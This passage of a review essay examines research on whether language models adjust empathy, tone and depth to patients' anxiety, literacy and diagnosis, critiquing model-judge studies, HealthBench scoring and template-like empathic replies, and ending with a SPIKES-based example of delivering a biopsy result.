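Between neutral and deflective patients, by contrast, the larger models shifted more. The shift correlated with model size at 0.45 for human-centered communication and 0.59 for content, which the researchers took as a sign that larger models adapt better to avoidant patients. But if a small shift counts as calibration and a large one as adaptation, almost any result would favor the larger models. The wider gap also means that the larger models did relatively worse with deflective patients, which is hard to read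 as better adaptation. With only six models in the analysis, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and both are well below that.

#### Good information, weak response to emotion

The averages for individual models show that thorough information and emotional support don't always go together. The table gives the judge's scores for six of the models.

| Model | Content coverage | Human-centered communication | Responding to emotions |
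|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.96 | 4.28 | 2.82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.68 | 4.27 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.62 | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.32 | 4.26 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 4.03 | 4.16 | 3.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.98 | 2.63 | 2.27 |

GPT-5-mini covered the content better than any other model but averaged 2.82 for responding to emotions. Under the judge's instructions, a conversation scores below 3.0 only if the model doesn't respond to the emotion a patient expressed or implied. The average includes neutral patients, who give a model little emotion to respond to, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini ignored the anxious ones. But the older GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.8 points higher, which is evidence that newer models aren't automatically better at this.

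GPT-5-mini also had the highest score of the 18 models for human-centered communication. Half of that score depends on whether the replies address the patient's questions, so a model can do well on it by giving relevant answers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model detected a patient's fear, even though the scale mentions empathy.

### Patients with low literacy

Most models scored lower on language, human-centered communication and strategy when patients had low health literacy, and scores also rose with education. If models adapted well, they would give low-literacy patients plainer explanations that suited them as well as fuller ones suited everyone else. Those plainer explanations could score just as well, because the judge was told to assess whether the language was easy to understand at the patient's stated level of education.

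The gap between high- and low-literacy patients widened with model size among the Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.97 for language and 0.86 for human-centered communication. Yao, Sun and colleagues suggest that patients with more education express themselves more clearly, making it easier for a model to reply well. A fixed style pitched at educated readers would produce the same gap. The judge may also have preferred the more articulate conversations as a whole.

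Whatever the explanation, the patients who most needed a model to adapt got communication that suited them less well. Yao, Sun and colleagues cite research in which 40% to 80% of patients forgot or misunderstood their discharge information soon after leaving hospital.

### How far did clinicians agree with the judge?

To check the judge, a nurse and a physician each looked at pairs of model outputs for the 49 cases and chose the better one. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

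kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two clinicians agreed with each other 85.7% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 79.6% of the time. With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so the kappas were 0.715 and 0.591. The judge was somewhat less reliable than a second clinician but much better than guessing.

This supports using the judge to decide which of two models communicated better. It gives less support to the finding about anxious patients, which depends on the judge applying the same standard to different kinds of patient. The clinicians weren't asked to compare a reply to an anxious patient with a reply to a deflective one.

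### Empathy by diagnosis

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write the short speech in which a physician tells a patient the diagnosis. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, gender, region of origin, education level and diagnosis, which was obesity, chronic ischemic heart disease, Alzheimer's disease or pancreatic cancer. The prompts also described obesity and heart disease as manageable, said that Alzheimer's had no cure, and gave a five-year survival rate of about 13% for pancreatic cancer at age 50. They did not ask for warmth, so this study is closer to a test of default style than DischargeSim was.

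GPT-4o and Claude then rated all the speeches from 1 to 3 for two kinds of empathy. Scores for cognitive empathy, which means understanding the patient's perspective, stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 for every diagnosis, so they had little room to rise. Scores for affective empathy, which means sharing and validating the patient's feelings, varied a good deal.

| Speeches by | Judge | Highest affective empathy | Lowest affective empathy |
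|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Alzheimer's (2.97) | Heart disease (2.28) |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Alzheimer's | Obesity |
| Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | Alzheimer's (2.61) | Heart disease (1.94) |
| Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 | Pancreatic cancer (2.31) | Heart disease (1.64) |

In every row, the highest score went to an illness with a grave outlook and the lowest to one described in the prompt as manageable. Where the researchers give figures, the gap is about 0.7 points, or a third of the scale's range. We would expect this pattern if models adjusted to emotional stakes, and it is the best evidence for the view that they adapt.

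There are two reasons for caution. The judges read the prompt along with the speech, so they may have found the same words more moving when the diagnosis was Alzheimer's. The ranking of conditions also only partly follows the stakes, since heart disease usually scored below obesity even though the prompt warned that its risks increase with age.

### Adjustment or bias?

Yao, Liu and colleagues describe the variation by diagnosis as a bias, but a warmer speech is good practice if someone with Alzheimer's needs more comfort than someone with manageable heart disease. The prompts contained no words from the patient, so the models had only the diagnosis and a few personal details. At best, the study shows that models adjust to the typical patient with a given illness.

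The case for calling it bias is stronger when tone varies with the patient's education. Both judges rated Claude's speeches about half a point lower on affective empathy when the patient had a medical degree than when the patient had at most a high school diploma. For GPT-4o's speeches, the difference was 0.30 with GPT-4o as the judge and a negligible 0.08 with Claude as the judge. Age may explain some of this, because children made up 12 of the 60 prompts in the least educated group and none in the other groups, and GPT-4o tended to rate speeches for children higher.

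A doctor with pancreatic cancer needs fewer definitions than other patients but may need just as much comfort. Models that treat expertise as a cue to write formally may add technical depth, which would suit this patient, but also adopt a cooler tone, which might not.

Four members of the research team rated some of GPT-4o's speeches and found those addressed to African women less affectively empathetic than those addressed to European women with the same education. Neither model judge found a significant difference. A patient's region of origin is no reason for less warmth, so the difference the human raters found would be a bias if it held up. But each group had only ten speeches, and the result (p = 0.029) was one of several comparisons.

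#### Reading level

The evidence is firmer for depth, because the researchers measured it with readability formulas instead of a judge. When the prompt stated the patient's education, Claude's speeches had a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 6.8 for patients with at most a high school diploma and 12.1 for those with a medical degree. GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Adjusting to a stated education level was an easier task than DischargeSim's, in which a model had to stay clear through a long conversation about drugs and doses.

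Even so, across five readability formulas the two models averaged between about ninth and thirteenth grade, above the sixth- to eighth-grade level usually recommended for public health materials. They also didn't write more plainly as the news got worse, since both models' speeches had their lowest grade levels for heart disease, not for Alzheimer's or pancreatic cancer. Clinicians are taught to simplify when the stakes rise, but these models seem to have adjusted their depth to education and not to how serious the illness was.

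### Can models judge their own empathy?

Yao, Liu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o inflates its own scores and Claude deflates its own. For affective empathy, GPT-4o gave its own speeches an average of 0.33 points more than Claude's, while Claude gave its own 0.26 points less than GPT-4o's. Both models therefore rated GPT-4o's speeches higher, which suggests a simpler explanation, that those speeches showed more affective empathy.

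| | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's speeches | 2.68 | 2.34 |
| Claude's speeches | 2.35 | 2.08 |

Both judges scored GPT-4o's speeches higher than Claude's, by similar amounts. GPT-4o also gave higher scores than Claude did, by 0.34 points on its own speeches and 0.26 on Claude's. If GPT-4o's speeches were simply warmer, we would see roughly these scores without any self-preference, with only the 0.08-point difference left to explain. The human raters' scores also fit this explanation. They were significantly lower than GPT-4o's scores for its own speeches, but not significantly different from Claude's.

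In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer judges. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Gemini was the most lenient, at 0.077 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude was the strictest, at 0.045 below it. Some judges seemed to favor or penalize models from their own company, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero after the researchers corrected for each judge's severity.

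A larger problem in *The Biased Oracle* is that the judges often disagreed about which speeches were empathetic. Their affective ratings correlated at 0.46 for Claude's speeches and only 0.28 for GPT-4o's. In HealthBench-Psych, by contrast, the three judges ranked the 20 models almost identically. Those judges had an easier task because they answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes much of the noise. Model judges therefore seem fairly dependable for ranking models on a detailed checklist, but much less so for rating the warmth of a single reply. Measuring adjustment with a judge requires many replies at each level of stakes and the same judge throughout.

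### Do newer models respond to severity?

*Please Reach Out* (November 2026) offers some support for the view that models adapt, although it concerns their advice and not their tone. It examines whether models refer people to professional help after they disclose a mental health problem. Models tended to do so more often when symptoms were more severe. Earlier conversation could lower the overall referral rate, but the increase with severity usually remained. The researchers nonetheless conclude that referral is not a robust behavior, because it depends so much on context.

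*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reaches a more skeptical conclusion from 27 models' answers to questions about mental health care. The share of answers that recommended consulting a professional ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. Among newer models, it was 84.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers call such advice a "house style" that does not depend on the question. But a model that recommends a professional in 85% of its answers could still do so for every serious problem and omit that advice only for minor ones.

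### How HealthBench grades depth

The most widely used test of whether a reply has the right depth is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and a model judge decides which criteria a reply meets. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who used it to test their own company's medical assistant, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points:

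score = points earned ÷ total positive points available

In one example, a clinician reports that a hemophilia patient's joint is still bleeding and their blood pressure is falling. A reply could earn 10 points for telling the clinician at once to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for giving the dose of clotting factor. It would lose 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant mentioned only the fluids, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, a score of −0.12.

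HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, two of which concern depth. The "response depth" theme tests whether a reply gives the right amount of detail for the task and the user. The "expertise-tailored communication" theme tests whether the language and explanation suit a layperson or a health professional. Each theme's score includes all the criteria for its conversations, and many of those criteria concern accuracy or completeness. A model can therefore score badly on response depth because it got the facts wrong.

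Criteria also fall into five categories, called axes. One axis, communication quality, covers whether the reply is clear, well organized and written at a suitable technical level. Another, context awareness, covers whether the reply accounts for cues such as the user's role or earlier messages and asks for missing information.

Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues published some of the latest scores by theme in *MedPsy* in November 2026. The scores cover small open models, including two that the researchers had trained for medical use. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns come from a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

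| Model | Expertise-tailored communication | Response depth | Communication quality (hard subset) | Context awareness (hard subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | 79.3 | 63.7 | 71.3 | 50.7 |
| MedPsy-1.7B | 76.3 | 56.3 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.0 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 58.0 | 74.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.7 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 9.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 62.7 | 48.7 | 71.7 | 11.8 |

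Every model scored 12 to 20 points lower on response depth than on expertise-tailored communication. This may mean judging how much to say is harder than judging who is asking, or only that the response-depth conversations are harder. The scores are also on the high side because they come from the most lenient of the researchers' three judges.

The last two columns are more relevant to adaptation. All six models communicated about equally well, but their context awareness scores ranged from 9.5 to 50.7. MedPsy-4B is a version of Qwen3-4B with further medical training, which doubled its context awareness score while communication quality fell slightly. Writing clearly and responding to the particular user are evidently separate skills, much as a model's average warmth is separate from how much it adjusts. A later section covers models that other researchers trained specifically to comfort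 patients.

#### The leading models

No scores by theme appear to be public for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Overall scores for slightly older models don't suggest steady progress. Flathers and colleagues found that, on the mental health conversations, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.610, marginally below the 0.624 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

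*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The Overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for expertise-tailored communication and 36.3% for response depth. However, the researchers counted only criteria for accuracy and completeness, so these scores measure how much correct information the Overviews contained, not whether they suited the reader.

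#### Longer answers score higher

HealthBench tends to reward length, so it may be a poor guide to how much a model should say in a serious conversation. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench's difficult conversations. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When scores were adjusted for length, it scored 25.3, behind Claude Opus 5 at 32.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.2. Without that adjustment, a model that gave a frightened patient two or three sentences and then waited for a reply would probably lose points for what it left out.

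*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that talk to patients, addresses length more directly. Its judge rates whether long or short replies suited the situation, based on the whole conversation. But the test also rewards a neutral tone, partly to penalize assistants that criticize patients' choices. Depending on how the judge applies "neutral", a model that became warmer after bad news might not score any higher.

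## The view that models keep one default style

Most of the evidence that models adapt comes from scores given by other models. Two human experts who read whole conversations judged the models less favorably. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) report in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* that most of the models' replies were polite, neutral and factual, and made little or no attempt to acknowledge what the patient might be feeling. Other researchers have found that models build sympathetic replies from the same few parts in much the same order. These findings are the main evidence that models write the same way whatever is at stake.

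### The HELP-Med conversations

Amelung and colleagues drew on HELP-Med, a collection of 1,800 conversations that members of the public had with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B or Command R+. Each participant acted out a written medical scenario, using a model to work out what might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. The researchers chose twelve conversations, four for each model, from the longest ones about two of the ten scenarios. In half of the twelve, the participant had picked the right next step.

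Two experts rated each conversation as negative, neutral or positive on four skills, using a tool they adapted from one for assessing medical school applicants. They did not know which model had taken part or whether the participant had chosen well. Sensitivity covers emotion words, empathy, validation and whether the patient would feel safe. Structuring means organizing the conversation, asking useful questions in time and fitting the information to the patient. Non-intrusiveness means respecting the patient's autonomy and involving them in decisions. Non-hostility mostly means staying polite, but the experts also withheld a positive rating when a model evaded an important question or kept sending the patient elsewhere.

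Before they discussed their differences, the experts agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one case they disagreed about a missing reply, which one expert took for a technical fault and the other for hostility.

The models did best on non-hostility, and GPT-4o received a positive rating for it in all four of its conversations. Structuring was the weakest skill, with no positive ratings for GPT-4o or Llama 3 across their eight conversations. Their sensitivity ratings were three positive, two neutral and three negative.

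### Sympathy at the wrong time

When the models did express sympathy, they often did so too early, in nearly the reverse of the pattern clinicians learn. They would say they were "sorry to hear" about the first complaint, then drop such language later, when they raised frightening possibilities.

In one conversation, a participant described abdominal pain bad enough to make them curl up. The model answered that the symptoms would probably be short-lived. The participant then said the pain had gone on for months and they had vomited twice in the past week. The model now called this a cause for concern and mentioned stomach ulcers and a series of tests. It didn't acknowledge that this might be alarming or explain why its assessment had changed. When the participant asked whether they needed to be seen that day, the model replied that it couldn't find any relevant information. It apologized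 twice in the published excerpt, both times for missing information.

Another conversation that began with abdominal pain received a clearly positive rating for sensitivity. The model sympathized, asked about food and stress, and suggested finding the cause together. Amelung and colleagues say the model showed concern and validation at suitable moments throughout, and they call the exchange one of the rare ones that flowed like a conversation between two people.

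Even this conversation is weak evidence of adjustment. The participant then said that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and followed big meals. Although the symptoms had begun to sound more serious, the model kept the same chatty tone and suggested that the participant might be eating too much or too quickly.

A third conversation shows a similar problem with depth. A participant playing a 26-year-old new mother reported exhaustion and breathlessness, and the model replied that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. After she added that she had almost fainted, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and low blood sugar, but did not mention a heart attack again. When she asked whether the situation was urgent, it gave general advice about when to seek care. Amelung and colleagues point out that the patient has to sort the information, judge the urgency and manage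 their fear all at once.

### How much can twelve conversations show?

Twelve conversations are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and the way the researchers chose them may have made the models look worse. A conversation can become long because the model keeps failing to answer, as it did in the first example. The three models also date from 2024, and all have successors.

Amelung and colleagues accept that the stakes were lower than in real use, which may have dampened participants' emotional responses. A volunteer acting out stomach pain probably gives fewer emotional cues than a patient who can't sleep because of it, so a neutral reply may have suited the message the model received. The study also included no doctors, so it can't show that clinicians would have done better on the same task.

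The ratings don't fit a single fixed style very well. Llama 3 received a positive rating for sensitivity in two conversations and a negative one in the other two. A model that wrote to everyone the same way should have scored more evenly. The study documents unreliable sympathy, which sometimes came at the wrong moment.

More recent work does show the weakness in structuring. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in full consultations based on health records, found that they tended to respond superficially to unclear answers and often failed to ask for clarification. It also found that the models showed too little empathy, although they met basic standards of medical ethics.

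### Defaults differ between products

If models have a default style, it differs from model to model. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini between April and August 2025. They asked each chatbot five questions, five times each, and collected 75 replies. The questions reflected the most common unmet needs of teenagers and young adults in treatment for melanoma. Two medical students rated the replies for empathy. The table gives the average scores for emotional responsiveness, on a scale from 1 to 10.

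| Subject of the question | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the cancer spreading | 7.53 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| What happens after treatment | 6.18 | 5.70 | 5.87 |
| Genetics | 4.33 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Hormone changes | 3.70 | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| Long-term side effects | 5.03 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Average | 5.35 | 4.36 | 4.40 |

ChatGPT scored about a point higher on average than Gemini and Copilot, which Jafarnia and colleagues describe as tending to be neutral and lacking in emotion. But the published scores for Gemini and Copilot are identical on four of the five questions, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. One set may therefore be wrong, and the figures can't be used to compare the two models with each other.

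Other comparisons also show differences between products. In *Evaluating the accuracy and communication quality of large language models*, which concerns a rare bone cancer in children, DeepSeek's answers were clinically sound but lacked emotional tone, while ChatGPT's and Claude's were more balanced.

The melanoma scores also count against the idea that each product has only one style. All three chatbots scored highest on the question about fear. ChatGPT scored nearly four points higher on that question than on the one about hormones. The replies about fear were also the easiest to read, at about a tenth-grade level, compared with nearly thirteenth grade for those about side effects. They weren't shorter, though. ChatGPT's averaged 522 words, compared with its overall mean of 482.

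All five questions began by saying that the patient was young and in treatment for metastatic melanoma, but only one mentioned worry. Jafarnia and colleagues conclude that the chatbots generally failed to infer distress unless the patient expressed it. A clinician would expect a 20-year-old with metastatic cancer who asks about long-term side effects to be frightened, even if the patient doesn't mention fear.

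On this evidence, the chatbots were fairly neutral by default and became less so when the patient named a feeling. This conclusion is tentative because the question about fear also asked for ways to cope, which invites a supportive answer from any writer. The replies about life after treatment also scored fairly well, even though the patient stated no emotion. The researchers ran no significance tests and didn't measure how closely the two students agreed.

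### The same steps in the same order

Different chatbots can give very similar supportive replies. In *Generative AI Chatbots as Digital Adjuncts for Sexual Health Information*, a man with prostate cancer raised the effect of treatment on his sex life. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all called his concern "completely understandable", in nearly the same sentence.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, measured this kind of repetition. They defined ten tactics that a writer can use to express empathy, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person wrote, giving advice or describing a similar experience. They then labeled each phrase in a reply with its tactic, which turned the reply into a string of letters, and looked for patterns that fitted as many of the strings as possible. The typical reply from a model began like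 this:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X is an expression of the writer's own emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", and the question mark means it is optional. [PV]+ is any run of paraphrasing and validation. It is followed by an optional further expression of emotion or a word of encouragement (E), and then by [AIP]+, which is any run of advice, information and paraphrasing. The template then alternates between support and advice.

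In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The full template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies, compared with 40% of replies by 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field. Readers still rated the models higher for empathy, at 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the human writers.

The researchers had designed the template around those replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts and three newer models. It fitted 60% of Qwen3's replies, 69% of GPT-4o's and 83% of Llama 3.3's, compared with 6% of comments by Reddit users.

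The 6% figure exaggerates the contrast because the template doesn't include personal stories, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments and in none of the replies from the first three models. The psychology graduates are a better comparison, since only 17% of their replies contained such a story. The study also didn't measure default style, because the prompt asked the models for an empathetic reply of 100 to 150 words. None of the posts came from a clinical conversation.

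A shared template doesn't rule out adjustment either. Two replies can follow the same steps even if one is light and the other grave. Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that the models' replies differ between contexts because they refer to what the person wrote, but argue that using one template across so many situations implies some insensitivity to context. Their match rates combine posts about travel and mental health, so they can't show whether the models departed from the template when the problem was serious.

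For clinical use, the template's lack of questions may matter more than its regularity. In the first study, no model asked a question in more than about 11% of its replies. A reply that moves straight from sympathy to advice skips the SPIKES steps of asking what the patient understands and wants to know.

#### People also have habits

Many writers will produce more varied text than one model, even if each always writes the same way, so the variety in the human replies is weak evidence that any one person adapts. The same problem affects *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support in which 16 models and a pool of 12 people continued the same 300 conversations. The models relied more heavily on a few strategies, mainly reassurance, acknowledgment and encouragement, while the people's use of strategies was more even.

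HEART does include one finding that points more directly to inflexibility. In 20 of the conversations, the person seeking support was angry, skeptical or resistant to help. The human supporters more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. Models that had outperformed the average person in ordinary conversations only matched the average person in these. Twenty conversations is a small sample. Hippocratic AI, which led the research, also has a conflict of interest because its own model ranks second on the leaderboard, but that is less of a concern here because the finding is unflattering to models in general.

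The most important comparison is whether clinicians adjust more than models do. *Unlikely Storyteller* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by OpenAI's o3-mini to 1,000 patients' questions from a Chinese consultation website with the original doctors' replies. Without special instructions, 69% of the model's replies contained no supportive statement, and the statements in the rest were often formulaic lines at the beginning or end. Of the doctors' replies, 93% contained no supportive statement.

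When the researchers then told the model to use storytelling and empathy, the share of its replies that linked the patient's emotion to their symptoms rose from 14% to 99%. Wang and colleagues call this style "always-on", and contrast it with doctors, who seem to say more when a case becomes urgent or emotional. But the evidence for this pattern in doctors comes largely from their metaphors and illustrative stories, and there were only about 31 of these in the 1,000 consultations. The model also worked from a summary of each question, which may have removed some emotional cues.

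### Newer models

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a current model keeps one default style. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from people venting and half from people seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. Two language models then checked each reply for certain behaviors and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 4.

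GPT-5.6 seems to use the same soothing behaviors nearly everywhere and to use them more strongly when someone is upset. Three soothing behaviors, including validation of the person's feelings, each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, which looks like a fixed habit. But replies to people who were venting scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for soothing than replies to people who wanted advice. Telling the model to act as a therapist raised soothing by 0.48 standard deviations, so the type of post made at least as much difference as an explicit change of role.

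The model judges' scores for soothing agreed well with those of two clinically trained raters on a sample of 60 replies, so this is better evidence than most work that uses model judges. But the venting and advice posts mostly came from different people and differed in other ways. Venting about a coworker can also involve more emotion than asking for advice about something serious.

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro descriptions of 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed, and asked whether to treat it. In one version the patient feared treatment, and in another the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone. The table shows how many replies opened by expressing empathy.

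| Model | Afraid of treatment | Afraid of no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 85% |

GPT-5.4 fits the view of a single default style almost perfectly. None of its 670 replies opened with empathy, and they averaged just under 100 words for each fear. Its style was terse and clinical, which shows that a uniform style need not be warm. Claude and Gemini did change their openings, but in opposite directions. Both fears concerned the same aneurysm, so neither clearly had higher stakes, and it is hard to say which model responded more appropriately.

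The researchers didn't analyze the wording of replies to a patient who expressed no fear, so their figures can't show how much any model adjusted to anxiety. They also measured empathy by searching for words on a list, which misses kindness expressed in other words. Even so, the study makes it hard to claim that all current models keep one style or that all of them adapt.

### How a fixed style can earn high ratings

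A model that never adjusts its tone can still score higher than clinicians in most comparisons of average empathy. Suppose a clinician and a model each answer ten messages, nine of them routine and one about a relapse. The clinician's replies score 3.2 for empathy on the routine messages and 4.8 on the relapse, while the model's score 4.2 on all ten. The model's average is 4.2 and the clinician's is 3.36, even though the clinician's reply about the relapse was more empathetic.

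Some of the qualities that readers rate highly also don't depend on the situation. In Ruben and colleagues' analysis of GPT-3.5, replies that seemed unhurried and used collaborative language tended to get higher empathy ratings, and the chatbot's replies seemed about equally unhurried across questions. Unlike a tired clinician, a model can be patient and thorough in every reply.

Raters also rarely see enough replies to notice a formula. Each rater in Ruben and colleagues' study read one reply, and each rater in the template study read four to eight, from a mix of people and models. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable only after several interactions. Patients who use a chatbot for weeks have that many. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients, some participants felt that formulaic responses lacked sincerity and trusted the model less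 as a result. A patient in PALL-AI (covered in the section on frightened patients) also complained of repeated lines.

Readers can miss differences in substance as well. Chi and colleagues showed 94 American adults the three versions of GPT-5.6's reply to the same post. The friend version more often agreed with the writer about who was to blame, while the therapist version more often offered another way to see the situation. The adults rated the versions about equally helpful, between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. If ratings barely reflect these differences, people may also give good ratings to a reply that is warm but unsuited to the moment.

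Model judges may add to the problem. In HEART, when human raters had no clear favorite, model judges that disagreed with them tended to prefer warm but generic replies. Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, argue that because these tools' effects on trust and safety are still unknown, health systems should measure both alongside empathy before adopting them.

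### Should a model express feeling at all?

Amelung and colleagues question whether patients want a machine to display emotion. They cite earlier research in which people disagreed about empathetic language from models, and some found the pretense of emotion offensive. The HELP-Med participants didn't treat the models as people. They typed single words without a greeting and changed the subject without explanation, which would irritate a doctor but is efficient with a chatbot. Amelung and colleagues suggest that researchers could work on how models gather information and put alarming statements in context, instead of training models to produce superficial apologies and condolences.

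In the earlier comparison, the physician put an alarming life expectancy in context for a frightened 28-year-old, which probably eased the patient's fear more than another sentence of sympathy would have. But the physician also began by saying sorry, so the example doesn't show that information can replace sympathy.

People also appear to miss emotional acknowledgment when a response lacks it. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, GPT pointed out a patient's mistake, reassured them that it wasn't too late to correct it, and proposed constructive steps. Human raters cared more about whether the supporter felt the patient's pain and validated their frustration. The researchers call GPT's answer "correct" but too forward-looking, and suggest that patients at such moments may need someone to listen more than they need life coaching.

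*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), which draws on 16,975 messages written by people, found that how empathetic people are by disposition was unrelated to their skill at communicating empathy. Words can therefore be well chosen without much feeling behind them, which weakens the objection that models shouldn't use emotional language because they have no feelings to express. Patients may still not accept such language from a model, since people value the same supportive reply less when they know that AI wrote it.

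Much of the disagreement eases if we separate claiming a feeling from acknowledging the patient's. "I'm heartbroken for you" claims a feeling that the model may not have, while "Anyone would be frightened by that result" acknowledges the patient's fear without claiming anything about the model. Gueorguieva and colleagues count these as different tactics, and the complaint about pretense applies mainly to the first. A model could acknowledge fear, ask what the patient has understood and explain an alarming number without claiming to feel anything itself.

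The HELP-Med experts' criteria for sensitivity rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry you feel that way", which are close to the displays that Amelung and colleagues doubt patients need. Models may therefore have received some of their low sensitivity ratings for leaving out phrases that many patients wouldn't miss. The low ratings for structuring are harder to excuse, because a frightened patient needs clear questions and well-ordered information from a machine at least as much as from a doctor.

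## Can a model deliver bad news?

A clinician who follows the SPIKES protocol for breaking bad news has to find out what the patient knows, wants to know and can bear, and each answer affects what the clinician should say next. Readers usually rate models' wording highly, but a kind and accurate message can still be the wrong one to send if it doesn't fit those answers.

Models can easily describe this sequence. In 2023 the oncologist Ranjana Srivastava asked ChatGPT for advice on delivering bad news. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Can ChatGPT help physicians deliver bad news to patients?*, Srivastava's favorite suggestion was a sentence doctors can use to check whether the patient is comfortable before going further.

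Armstrong, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the use of artificial intelligence and human guidance*, asked ChatGPT-4 and a human discussion group, "What is the best way to break bad news?" Doctors and lay representatives on UK medical training committees then rated both sets of advice without knowing the source. Eleven principles appeared in both sets. For each one, 93% to 100% of raters agreed with ChatGPT's version, which was always rated at least as highly as the human one.

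In their comments, the raters were less comfortable with fixed steps. A cancer specialist warned against "rushing through a prepared spiel", and a geriatrician wrote that breaking bad news often takes more than one conversation. A respiratory physician had found that some patients are irritated when a doctor remarks on their emotions. A palliative care doctor thought that offering support services too quickly can imply that grief is abnormal. Chatbots are prone to remarking on emotions and to offering support services too quickly, so a model that knows the steps may still apply them badly.

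### One biopsy result, told in two ways

Suppose a 46-year-old woman has had a biopsy of a lump in her breast. The report appears in her patient portal on a Friday evening, five days before her appointment. It reads "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, estrogen receptor positive". She pastes it into a chatbot and asks what it means.

In one reply, the model could express sympathy, tell her she has breast cancer, and explain the grade and receptor status. It could then describe surgery, radiotherapy and hormone treatment, suggest questions for her doctor and give the number of a support line. Every sentence could be accurate and kind, and most raters would probably score the reply highly for empathy. But it would suit her only if she already knew cancer was possible, wanted to find out that evening, and could think about treatment seconds after learning the diagnosis. According to *Breaking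 Bad News in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, strong emotion and the amount of new information can make patients forget up to two-thirds of what they hear.

SPIKES reverses this order. *How to Effectively Communicate Dismal Diagnoses in Dermatology and Venereology* sums up its main idea as "Before you tell, ask". The model's first message would ask what her doctor had said about the reason for the biopsy, and whether she would like to go through the result now or wait until someone was with her. If she wanted to know now, the model would warn her that the news was serious, give the diagnosis in one sentence, and stop. If she replied "I knew it", she might be ready to hear about treatment, but if she replied "but I feel fine", the model would need to spend more time on the diagnosis first.

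A text model can ask questions and hold back detail, but its questions may reveal the result. For example, offering to wait for a relative before explaining a report suggests that the news is bad. A doctor ordering a biopsy can avoid this by asking then, before anyone knows the result, how much the patient wants to know. A patient may not mention the biopsy to the model until they have the report. The model could ask everyone the same question whatever the report showed, but this would briefly frighten people whose results were fine.

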